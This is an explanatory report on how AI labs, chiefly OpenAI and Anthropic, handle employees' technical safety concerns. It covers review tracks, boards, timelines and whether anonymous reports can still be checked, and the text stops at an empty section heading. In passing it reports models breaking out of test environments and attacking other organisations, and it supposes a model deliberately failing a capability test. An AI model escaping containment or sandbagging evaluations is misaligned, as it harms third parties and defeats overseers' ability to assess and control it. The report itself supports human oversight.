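# Internal escalation channels for technical safety concerns at AI labs

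## What is an internal escalation channel, and why do AI labs have one?

An internal escalation channel is a defined route inside a company for taking a concern past the people who would normally settle it. A researcher at an AI lab who thinks a model's safety tests are too weak would ordinarily tell the team that ran them or a manager. If that doesn't resolve the concern, or if the researcher is afraid to try it, the researcher can use the channel to tell compliance staff, senior officers or sometimes a board committee. People who use the channel can usually stay anonymous.

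Many companies run hotlines for reporting fraud and harassment. The labs that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, also want theirs to handle technical safety concerns, which are worries about what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its tests and safeguards are adequate, whether or not anyone broke a rule. These concerns can be hard to handle because the executive whose decision a report criticises may be one of the people who receive it, and the directors it eventually reaches may not know enough about the technology to tell who is right.

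One argument for an internal escalation channel is that staff can see risks before outsiders can. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* (December 2025) points out that catastrophic risks could emerge long before a lab releases a model, when hardly anyone outside can see them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". (According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI had just dismissed all three, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which the three called a pretext.) A channel also serves the lab's own interests, since a problem that senior management hears about early is less likely to end up in a newspaper. However, Transformer notes that executives worry that their companies will become unmanageable, or that staff will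 give away trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

### Debate, regulators and the press

Most safety disagreements never reach a formal channel, and OpenAI, at least, prefers it that way. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026), the company tells staff that ordinary discussion is often the best place for AI safety concerns, because judging them "can be a high context endeavor", meaning that it takes a lot of background knowledge. OpenAI also asks staff who lose an argument to consider whether the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

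That request is fair, because a lab would get little done if every lost argument became a case. But it is hard to follow in the cases that matter most, because an employee who wants to escalate will often think the reasoning was unsound.

Unlike debate, escalation gives someone outside the team the job of logging a concern, following it up and telling the person who raised it when the review is over. Nobody has that job in a meeting or a chat thread, so a concern raised there can be forgotten.

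A report to a regulator goes outside the company. OpenAI says its staff may go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, the US financial regulator), Congress or the California Attorney General without telling the company first. These bodies have legal powers that a compliance team lacks, and the reporter may have protection under statute as well as the employer's promise. Going to the press is riskier. On the web page that introduces its policy, OpenAI (2026) keeps its ban on revealing trade secrets, except for disclosures that the law protects.

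People tend to take these steps in order. The Transformer article's writer, a reporter who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, says that almost all of them had tried an official channel and failed before approaching the media or legislators. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, reports that in 75% of successful SEC cases in 2021, the insider had reported internally first. The figure suggests that a company often gets a chance to hear a concern before an outsider does. It is weak evidence of how well internal channels work, because it leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem and everyone who gave up.

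### Three kinds of concern

Some reports allege that a person broke a law or a company policy. For example, a colleague might notice that an engineer bypassed access controls to read restricted data. The facts may be hard to establish, but the question is clear, and investigators can probably answer it from the system logs.

In other reports, called noncompliance reports, employees claim that the lab has not followed its own safety framework, the published rules by which it tests and safeguards dangerous models. For example, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks (from misaligned behaviour or from automated research) well beyond those of any model it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic misses that deadline, an employee can report it, and the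 claim is easy to check by counting the days.

In another kind of case, which this report calls a disputed safety judgement, the employee thinks the new model's risks are plainly greater and the people in charge disagree. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so no deadline has been missed. Unless someone acted in bad faith, nobody has broken a rule, but the safety judgement may still be wrong.

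DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report from September 2026, describes how two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on time. Models later broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations. As the newspaper describes it, the employees' complaint did not depend on anyone having broken a rule.

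Disputed judgements are common in AI safety because few of the rules are specific. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, and that one party's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". Version 3 of the RSP, from February 2026, relies more on judgement. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic asks developers for strong arguments that their systems are safe, instead of the fixed AI Safety Levels of earlier versions, and it describes the goals in its own safety roadmap as "not hard commitments". This probably turns some would-be noncompliance reports into disputed judgements, because an employee may find the lab's safety argument weak even though the lab did supply one.

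*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that many of the most serious risks from frontier AI are not yet illegal, so whistleblower protections that cover only reports of lawbreaking miss them. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst interviewed by Transformer, doubts that even a public-health standard would clearly cover risks like AI persuasion.

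A hotline built for fraud and harassment is therefore poorly suited to technical safety concerns. An investigator in a misconduct case gathers documents, interviews the people involved and decides whether someone broke a law or a policy. When the dispute is over a safety judgement, there may be no culprit. The documents are evaluation results that a compliance officer cannot interpret without help, and the experts who could help may have taken part in the decision.

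OpenAI's first published policy, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), listed AI safety among the things to report, but only when it involved a violation of law, regulation or company policy. It directed complaints about business or policy choices, including research plans and product launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee who thought a launch was unsafe but couldn't name a broken rule might well have had the complaint handled by the people who had planned the launch.

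The 2026 version creates a separate category for AI safety concerns, which covers any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The review's stated aim is to determine whether the right decision makers are making, or have made, the decision with sufficient information. This makes the review procedural. OpenAI does not promise a technical review of whether the reported safety claim is correct, although its compliance staff do consult subject experts.

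In a survey that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said that their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover credible safety concerns that may not break any specific policy. xAI said it covered only breaches of law. But OpenAI's answer linked to its October 2024 policy, whose text barely supports the claim. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's answer, because it had published no policy at the time, or Google DeepMind's, which relied partly on internal documents.

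### The bodies a report may meet

No report meets all of these, and some exist at only one company.

- The manager is the usual first stop. OpenAI expects its managers to pass concerns on promptly.
- The compliance team runs the reporting line, sorts the reports and tracks them to closure. At Anthropic it goes by the name "Integrity & Compliance".
- The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the Anthropic executive responsible for carrying out the RSP. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and by default also receives reports that the company has breached the policy.
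- The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) is an internal OpenAI group that reviews model risks and safeguards and advises the leadership.
- The audit committee is the board committee that oversees accounts and controls. It usually hears of serious misconduct, and OpenAI's compliance staff may notify it when an allegation is grave enough.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to OpenAI's board. It oversees safety and can delay a model release, and OpenAI has also given it the job of approving the framework for model launches.
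- The full board is the last stop inside the company. Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates on noncompliance reports, and prompt notice of any that the company substantiates and that involve a material safety risk.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an Anthropic body separate from the board. Anthropic briefs it regularly on model risks and needs its approval for the choice of outside reviewers, but the RSP does not list it among the recipients of noncompliance reports.

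### From the Right to Warn letter to published policies

OpenAI had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, before most outsiders took an interest in such channels. OpenAI dates the line to April 2024, but it had earlier told a group of senators that the line began in March, according to a letter the Office of Senator Warren (2024) published that August.

A dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements drew attention in May 2024. The company had routinely required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who broke the promise could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage and later told senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former staff.

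On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, because it covers mainly illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements that cover risk-related criticism, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed.

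The signatories asked each company to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could raise risk-related concerns with the company's board, regulators, and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". William Saunders, one of the signatories, explains in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that this process was for confidential information related to a concern. In return, the signatories accepted that staff should use the process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they said, staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public.

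Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI replied by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee. This met only part of the request. The policy OpenAI published that October addressed officers, employees and extended workers but did not mention former staff. It let people go to regulators but gave them no anonymous way to do so, and it sent only certain categories of concern to a board committee. Neither that policy nor its 2026 successor names an independent expert organisation as a recipient. This matters most when safety judgements are disputed, because an outside body with relevant expertise could have offered the technical review that OpenAI's own process does not promise.

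Labs were slow to publish their policies, and mostly did so under pressure. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal law, in part by requiring staff to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such disclosures. That October, it became the first frontier lab to publish its policy, a three-page document. The news outlet Transformer questioned how much of this was public relations.

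In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to get the other labs to follow. One AI company, which AIWI's founder declined to name, answered with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic published its policy on RSP noncompliance in December 2025, and AIWI credited it with being the first to act without being prompted by a scandal or a regulator. In January 2026, shortly after new California rules on such channels took effect, OpenAI expanded its own policy to 13 pages. AIWI judged the expanded policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), and noted that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published theirs.

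Anthropic's policy is much narrower than OpenAI's. It covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and leaves other misconduct to policies that the company had not made public when the document appeared. An Anthropic employee who thinks the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) followed every rule but misread the evidence would have to raise that concern outside the published policy.

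## What happens to a report inside OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs?

Suppose a lab is about to release a new model, and its evaluation team has tested whether the model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The model failed all ten attempts, and the team concluded that it lacks the capability. A researcher elsewhere in the company reads the results and thinks that ten attempts were too few and that the test therefore understated the risk.

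If a model succeeds on any single attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about an 87% chance in 200. It would fail all ten attempts in the team's test about nine times out of ten, but an attacker who let it try 200 times would probably get in.

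The evaluation team can reasonably reply that a real attacker might not get 200 tries, because failed break-ins alert the defenders. The attempts also may not be independent, since a model that fails because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail the 200th time for the same reason. And longer tests use computing time just before a launch, when the lab has little to spare. Both sides could hold their views in good faith, which makes this a disputed safety judgement.

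Something similar has happened at Anthropic. In an October 2024 entry in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, which draw out a model's best performance. One was best-of-N, in which the model tries a task N times and the testers keep the best result. Anthropic said that it found the gap while reviewing its own compliance with the policy, that it had disclosed it in an internal report, and that the risk of having seriously underestimated the models was low. It also began tracking such gaps. An employee who disagreed that the risk was low would have been in much the same position as the researcher in the example.

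### At OpenAI

OpenAI's current policy (OpenAI, 2026) sorts reports into two tracks, "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns", based on what they allege. If the researcher works at OpenAI, the complaint about ten attempts would fit the safety track well, because OpenAI's examples of safety concerns include gaps in red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses before others do), gaps in launch processes, and emerging risks from new capabilities.

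The same facts could go to the misconduct track if someone broke a policy intentionally. OpenAI's definition of misconduct includes intentional violations of its policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI, while its list of safety concerns includes noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework. So if the evaluation team broke a testing rule by mistake, that is a safety concern, but if a manager cut the number of attempts to keep the score down, knowing that a policy forbade it, that is misconduct. The researcher will seldom know which happened, because they have only a number in an evaluation report. OpenAI encourages people who are unsure whether they have seen misconduct to report it anyway, but does not explain how a case changes tracks if evidence of intent turns up later.

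OpenAI prefers that researchers talk to the evaluation team first but does not require it, and staff may escalate a safety concern "at any time". They can write to the Compliance team or use the anonymous Integrity Line, which Compliance also manages. Staff reporting misconduct can also go to a manager, HR, the legal department or the security investigators.

The researcher doesn't have to be right about the test, because OpenAI promises protection from retaliation to anyone who reports in good faith. For a safety concern, that means reasonably believing that it needs further attention. OpenAI also counts contractors as personnel. It asks them to go to their own employer first in some cases, but not when the concern involves OpenAI's employees, so a contractor who helped run the test could report a concern about it directly to OpenAI.

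#### The review

Compliance then goes through the report with "relevant subject matter experts". AIWI points out that OpenAI leaves open whether these experts come from inside or outside the company. Its earlier survey answers suggest that they will usually be colleagues. In November 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff could consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards. It did not claim to have AI experts within the whistleblowing function, standing agreements with outside consultants, or a budget to hire outside AI experts without management's approval. (In another answer, OpenAI said that the function could engage external expertise without approval, which is hard to square with this.)

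This matters in the example because the people at OpenAI who know most about the intrusion test are probably the people who designed it. OpenAI promises to rule out conflicts of interest before it assigns a case on the misconduct track, but it makes no such promise on the safety track.

Because the review is procedural, its outcome may depend more on what the decision makers had read than on whether ten attempts were too few. If the launch memo said only that the model had failed the intrusion test, the people who approved the launch lacked a fact they needed, and Compliance has good reason to escalate. But if the memo gave the number of attempts and defended it, and the right executives accepted the defence, Compliance can conclude that the appropriate people have already made a business or policy decision. The review can then end, even if ten attempts were far too few.

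A report is therefore more likely to go further if the researcher shows what the memo left out, such as a chart of how the model's success rate rises with more attempts. This makes the objection procedural rather than technical, and OpenAI's process is designed to handle procedural objections.

If Compliance and the experts escalate the report, it may go to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI gives no criteria for choosing among them beyond "as appropriate". The SAG seems the natural choice for a dispute about a capability test, but it may have already seen this test in its ordinary work, in which case it would be reviewing its own advice. The SSC's directors may not be able to judge the number of attempts for themselves.

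OpenAI does not promise to hold a launch while any of this goes on.

#### Not a formal investigation

OpenAI says its safety process is not a formal investigation, whereas a complaint made through its misconduct track is formally investigated. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, then assigns it to an investigator. The investigator interviews the people involved, discusses the findings with HR or others who need to know, and reports to an appropriate manager to agree on the outcome and any discipline. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who reported gets an update within 30 days of the report. In some cases, such as those involving harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may check on that person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

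The safety track lacks most of this. OpenAI does not promise interviews or a finding on whether the researcher was right. It says that Compliance will follow up with the researcher and report when the review has ended. It also describes part of Compliance's job as "helping ensure timely consideration", but sets no deadline. AIWI praises the new deadlines as an answer to its earlier criticism, but does not mention that they appear only in the misconduct part of the policy.

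There are reasons to keep the process informal. Investigators look for wrongdoing, and colleagues who feel accused may stop discussing a test frankly. A quick conversation between Compliance, an expert and the head of evaluations might settle the matter in an afternoon, when an investigation would take weeks. The lack of a deadline is harder to defend. If the model launches in ten days and the review takes three weeks, the researcher gets an answer about a model already in use. The misconduct deadlines wouldn't fully solve this, since an update on day 30 would also come too late. The review in this example needs a deadline tied to the release, and OpenAI has not published one.

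AIWI also found that the policy has no appeal process and no way for a dissatisfied employee to take a concern directly to the SSC. In the November 2025 survey, OpenAI had said that staff could submit reports to a board member or board committee, but its published list of reporting channels includes neither.

#### What the 2026 policy changed

The researcher would have fared worse under OpenAI's old three-page policy (OpenAI, 2024), because the complaint would probably have gone back to the teams in charge of the launch. The policy set no deadlines, and it provided that people who gave their names "may" receive feedback, case by case.

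The old policy also asked staff not to conduct their own review or investigation, in case they compromised the official one. That is sensible in a fraud case, where an employee's inquiries might alert the suspect. In a technical dispute, it could stop staff from gathering the best evidence, such as a rerun with 200 attempts to show that ten were too few. The 2026 policy drops the request.

The other large change is that Compliance now coordinates the process. The 2024 policy named the legal department as a place to report and as the contact for questions, and AIWI objected that company lawyers have a duty to protect the company. AIWI counted 8 of its 13 recommendations as at least partly met, including 3 of the 5 it had called critical, though it still could not tell how independent Compliance is of the lawyers, HR and the executives. AIWI shared its findings with OpenAI before the new policy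 came out, but OpenAI said a revision was already under way, so AIWI can't take full credit for the changes.

In July 2026, the web page on which OpenAI introduces the policy still presented the January version.

### At Anthropic

Anthropic's published channel covers only its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so the researcher must first identify a breached commitment in that policy. Running a test with too few attempts does not obviously breach it.

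The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets no minimum number of attempts. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to share what it finds. It also says it intends its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months, to be direct and candid. The researcher could argue that ten attempts fell short of significant effort, or that a Risk Report was not candid if it left the number out. The second argument seems stronger, because an omission is easier to show than a lack of effort.

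A complaint about weak elicitation used to be easier to support. When Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that its tests had lacked some elicitation techniques, it listed this among the places where it had fallen short of "the full letter" of its policy. By its own account, then, a weakly elicited test could count as noncompliance under the first RSP. The current version leaves more to judgement, so whether a similar weakness counts as noncompliance is more open to argument.

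#### From informal question to formal report

Anthropic released a revised noncompliance policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. The revision helps with this uncertainty by adding a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. The researcher can ask whether a weak test might count as a breach before accusing anyone. This may be the most useful part of the policy for someone who has a technical doubt but doesn't want to start a case against colleagues.

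If the answer doesn't satisfy the researcher, they can then file a formal report by email or through a hotline that an outside company runs. AIWI identified the hotline in the December 2025 version as NAVEX, a commercial reporting service. AIWI also noted that the channel seemed open to research partners and outside evaluation organisations, but wanted Anthropic to confirm how far that access went. An outside tester who had seen the ten attempts might therefore be able to use it.

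At Anthropic, a formal report gets a case manager, and by default the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) investigates it. Jared Kaplan was the RSO when AIWI wrote. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires that staff have a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO, and it sets different rules for complaints about the RSO's own conduct.

In a technical case, it helps to have the RSO investigate because the job already involves reading evaluation results. The RSO should be able to follow an argument about ten attempts versus 200 without help, while an OpenAI compliance officer probably could not. But the RSO may have relied on the disputed test when approving the model. The RSO also interprets the RSP, and so would decide how much effort counts as "significant".

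Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, taking proportionate corrective action if it substantiates them, and documenting both the reports and its findings. The RSP sets no deadline more specific than "promptly", so a report made ten days before a launch is no more guaranteed an answer in time than it would be at OpenAI.

#### What reaches the board

If the RSO agrees with the researcher that the test breached the RSP and that the model may well be able to break into networks, Anthropic must promptly notify the directors, and it may also tell the public. If the RSO decides that the test was weak but broke no rule, the report goes into the board's next quarterly update, which could be up to three months away. The model might be on sale for most of that time. The directors would still learn that someone had objected, whereas OpenAI makes no comparable promise about safety concerns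 that its Compliance team decides not to escalate. How much Anthropic's directors could learn from the update depends on its level of detail, which the RSP does not specify.

#### A better route for a technical objection?

The researcher might do better to object to the number of attempts through feedback on the Risk Report than through the noncompliance process. While preparing a Risk Report, Anthropic asks for comprehensive internal feedback on it, focusing on weaknesses in method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The objection fits that request, and the researcher can raise it without alleging a breach.

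The internal feedback goes with the draft to the CEO and the RSO, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. After they approve the report, they must promptly share it, their decision and the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So a purely technical objection can reach both bodies without being recast as another kind of complaint, which neither company's formal reporting channel guarantees.

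This route has weaknesses too. Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so the chance to comment on a particular test may come after the model's release. Anthropic does publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the RSP does not extend the feedback procedure to that analysis. The board and the Trust normally see the feedback only after the CEO and the RSO have decided. They must give their own approval, however, when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other developers already create. The RSP requires Anthropic to investigate noncompliance reports but does not require anyone to answer feedback.

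Outside reviewers could also pick up the objection. When Anthropic commissions an external review of a Risk Report, it asks the reviewers to assess the reasoning and say where they disagree. The RSP requires such a review only for very capable models whose public reports leave out important information, or when the Trust asks for one. The roughly annual outside check on whether Anthropic has followed the RSP would help the researcher less, because it covers procedure, not whether the risk judgements were sound.

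The last possibility is the separate Whistleblowing and Anti-retaliation Policy for employees listed on Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page. Anthropic's survey answers suggest that it covers safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. If it does, an employee could formally raise the complaint about ten attempts under it. But outsiders cannot read the policy, so they cannot tell who would review the complaint or what question the reviewer would ask.

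### The published routes side by side

The table separates OpenAI's two tracks because their promises differ so much.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: RSP noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policies | Any good-faith worry that the technology could cause harm | Possible breaches of the RSP |
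| Ways in | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators, Integrity Line | Ordinary discussion, Compliance, Integrity Line | Informal inquiry, email, outside hotline |
| Who examines it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance with subject experts | The RSO by default |
| Question they ask | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide, on enough information? | Did Anthropic breach the RSP? |
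| Timing | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, update within 30 days, sometimes a check 30–45 days after closing | No number of days | "Promptly" |
| Possible results | Discipline, changes to policies or processes | No further action, or escalation to senior leadership, the SAG or the SSC | Corrective action, possibly public notice |
| What the board hears | The audit committee may hear of serious allegations | The SSC hears if the concern goes that far | Quarterly updates on all reports, prompt notice of substantiated and material ones |
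| The ten-attempts complaint | Fits if someone broke a testing policy on purpose | Fits | Fits if the researcher can tie it to a promise in the RSP |

No one in any column has the explicit job of deciding whether ten attempts were enough. Someone may still answer that question along the way. OpenAI's experts might tell Compliance that the researcher has a point, and Anthropic's RSO can hardly judge "significant effort" without forming a view on the test. But either company could follow its own policy fully and close the report without anyone having worked out whether the model can break into the network.

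### Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and others

Other labs have published much less, so most of what outsiders know comes from the labs' own answers to questionnaires.

Google DeepMind makes the most generous claims. In the November 2025 survey, it appears to have said that its whistleblowing function has its own AI experts, can consult others inside the company, and can hire outside ones without management's approval. It also appears to have claimed deadlines of 7 days for acknowledging a report, 30 for updates and 90 for a final outcome. If it misses them, employees may escalate inside the company and to regulators. On paper, the researcher would be better off there than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because an AI expert would look at the report and a missed deadline would have consequences, although 90 days is long compared with a launch schedule.

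These details are hard to check. Google DeepMind said its policy was public, citing Google's code of conduct and "several internal policies" on whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute did not accept the code as a substitute for a public policy. The July 2025 edition of its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) rated the company's disclosure as fragments, based on the code of conduct that covers all of Alphabet, Google's parent. The November edition found no public-facing policy. The deadlines and the in-house experts, if they are documented at all, are presumably in the internal policies.

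xAI's answers changed within a few months. In July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that its HR department oversaw whistleblowing, that investigators needed management's approval before they could start, and that employees could not report anonymously. It also had no arrangement for giving investigators technical expertise. By November it said that its compliance or legal department was in charge, that the function could open investigations by itself, even into senior management, and that anonymous reports were possible.

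In July, xAI said its policy covered credible safety concerns even if no specific rule was broken, but in November it said the policy covered only violations of laws and regulations. The policy would therefore have covered the researcher's complaint in July, when the investigators needed permission and had no experts to ask, but not in November, when they were free to investigate. Because xAI kept the policy private, it is unclear whether the company rewrote it or just filled in the form differently.

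Meta does not appear in the November survey. According to the July edition of the indicator, its code of conduct refers to a whistleblowing policy, it has an integrity line, and it publishes its harassment policy in full. Employees therefore have somewhere to send a report, but outsiders do not know whether Meta would treat a doubt about a capability test as a safety matter, a personnel matter or neither.

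Even less is public about the other labs. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, declined to answer the whistleblowing questions in both surveys. The Future of Life Institute recorded no transparency from DeepSeek in July 2025. AIWI found in December 2025 that the French company Mistral had published its policy only in fragments or not at all.

The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks the labs in roughly the same order. For governance and accountability, it gives Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, with failing grades for Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each grade combines four governance indicators, so it is only a rough guide to how a lab would treat a report about ten attempts.

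## Can a technical report stay anonymous and still be checked?

Suppose the researcher who objects to the ten attempts doesn't want the evaluation team to know who complained. OpenAI and Anthropic both let staff report through a platform. This is a website, usually with a phone line, that an outside company typically runs for the employer.

The researcher opens the reporting page without logging in to a company account, describes the concern and attaches any files. The platform issues a password for the case, which the researcher uses to log back in, read the company's questions and answer them. Staff with access to the case can see the text, files and messages, but not the researcher's name. At OpenAI, those staff are on the Compliance team, which shares what it learns with a few others who need to know. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receives the report by default.

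### What the labs promise, and where the promises stop

OpenAI tells staff who use its Integrity Line anonymously that "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity". Metadata is information about a submission other than its contents, such as the sender's internet address. If Compliance wants more facts or a meeting, it sends the request through the line, and the reporter can refuse. Anthropic also says it cannot identify people who report anonymously through its hotline. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed the labs in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they had technical measures to protect a reporter's identity, while xAI said its policy specified none.

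These promises cover only the platform. An email to Compliance normally identifies the sender, and so does a question to a manager. If the researcher asks about the test through Anthropic's pathway for informal questions, and an anonymous report about it arrives a week later, whoever answered the question can guess who wrote the report. OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion, but a researcher who follows that advice and argues with the evaluation team first has given up much of their anonymity before opening the platform.

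The researcher can also leave traces on the lab's own systems. OpenAI's policy links to the Integrity Line through a public web address and an internal shortcut. Someone who clicks the shortcut on a work laptop may appear in the company's network logs even if the platform shares nothing with the company, so a personal phone is safer. Attached files contain metadata, such as an author's name, and the lab may record who downloaded them. OpenAI does not say whether the line removes metadata from attachments.

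### How the content can identify the reporter

Even a perfect platform cannot hide what the researcher knows. Suppose 40 people know about the intrusion test and its ten attempts. Eight of them have seen the logs, and two of those eight, including the researcher, have already objected to the test in meetings.

If the report states only that ten attempts were too few, a reader who knows nothing else has a 1 in 40 chance of guessing the author. If it adds that the model got most of the way into the network on its seventh attempt, which is recorded only in the logs, the chance rises to 1 in 8. If it also includes an argument that only the two objectors made, the chance rises to 1 in 2.

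A reader would probably suspect the two objectors sooner than that. Suppose each of them is k times as likely to file a report as each of the six other people who saw the logs. Once the report includes details from the logs, the probability that one of the objectors wrote it is 2k/(2k + 6), which is about 63% for k = 5 and 77% for k = 10. The reader may still be wrong, because someone outside the eight could have heard about the seventh attempt. That doesn't help much, since the suspicion then falls on a colleague who never reported anything.

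A compliance officer who wasn't in the meetings can't do much to narrow down who wrote an anonymous report, but the evaluation team can. To check the report's technical claims, Compliance has to show its substance to someone who understands the test, and the people who understand it best are also the most likely to recognise whose argument it is. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it can shield case details when it consults internal experts, which helps if the expert doesn't need those details to judge the claim.

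Research on academic papers gives a rough idea of how much a report's content alone reveals about its author. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave a language model a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors, all experts in the field. The model ranked the true author first 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Twenty graduate researchers who tried the same task on machine-learning papers scored 11%, which is worse than guessing, so chance is the better baseline.

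The model did much worse when the other four candidates had research profiles that closely overlapped with the true author's. Its shortlists then averaged 2.78 names out of five and included the true author about 51% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 56% expected from random shortlists of that size. When the other candidates came from unrelated fields, the shortlists were shorter and included the true author 84% of the time. This suggests that a report's content easily identifies the only statistician in a group of security engineers, but may not distinguish between two people with the same job.

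These were papers, not hotline reports. Gloire and Mitra used older models so that the papers could not have been in the training data, and newer models may do better. A colleague inside the lab also has information the model lacked, such as who said what in which meeting.

Writing style can also help identify who wrote a report. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) combined measurements of style with a language model's reasoning and could attribute news articles to their writers with high accuracy. A short report gives such a system less evidence. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a paper on disguising writing style, cites the researcher Jacques Savoy's view that attribution becomes highly reliable at around 10,000 words, and a hotline report might have 500. However, the same paper quotes a finding that people with distinctive styles and narrow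 interests are easier to re-identify, and many AI safety specialists fit that description. If a report's content has already narrowed the candidates to two people, a weak clue from style may be enough to identify the writer.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A technical claim is hard to check without logs, configurations and results. In the intrusion test, the configuration would include the model's tools and the time limit for each attempt, either of which might matter as much as the number of attempts. Yet Anthropic's noncompliance policy asks reporters to leave out sensitive code and protected technical details.

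This rule is reasonable because an outside company runs the hotline, and an attacker or competitor could use a detailed account of how a model nearly broke into a network. But the rule can remove the part of the report that would convince an expert, and a vague report may not lead to any action. OpenAI, whose policy contains no similar request, warns that it might be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

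The table shows what each detail would add in the example and how many people could plausibly have written the report once that detail is included.

| What the report includes | What a reviewer can check | Likely reporters |
|---|---|---|
| "The intrusion test was too weak" | Very little without asking for more | 40 |
| The model had only ten attempts | The number, and how much ten failures can prove | 40 |
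| The seventh attempt nearly succeeded | The log of that attempt | 8 |
| An argument that only the two objectors made | The full reasoning | 2 |
| Results of the researcher's own rerun with 200 attempts | The new results against the old ones | 1, if the lab records who ran it |

The number of attempts is the most useful detail, because it gives the reviewer something definite to check without narrowing down who could have made the complaint. A model that succeeds on a quarter of its attempts would still fail ten in a row about 6% of the time, and anyone who knows there were ten attempts can work this out. So this complaint can probably stay anonymous and still be checked properly.

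Other complaints can't stay anonymous and still be checked. If the researcher had read the logs and thought the model was failing on purpose, the report would need to cite the suspicious passages, and only eight people could have written it. The rerun is the worst case for the researcher, because the best evidence would also identify them.

Removing names from the evidence isn't enough to keep a report anonymous. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, 2025) found that a commercial tool for stripping out personal information failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset, because harmless-looking details still allowed inferences about people. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals, reduced the risk but made the text much less useful. Similarly, a researcher who makes the details of a safety test vaguer is harder to identify, but the report is harder to check.

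### Ways around the problem

#### Pointing to the evidence

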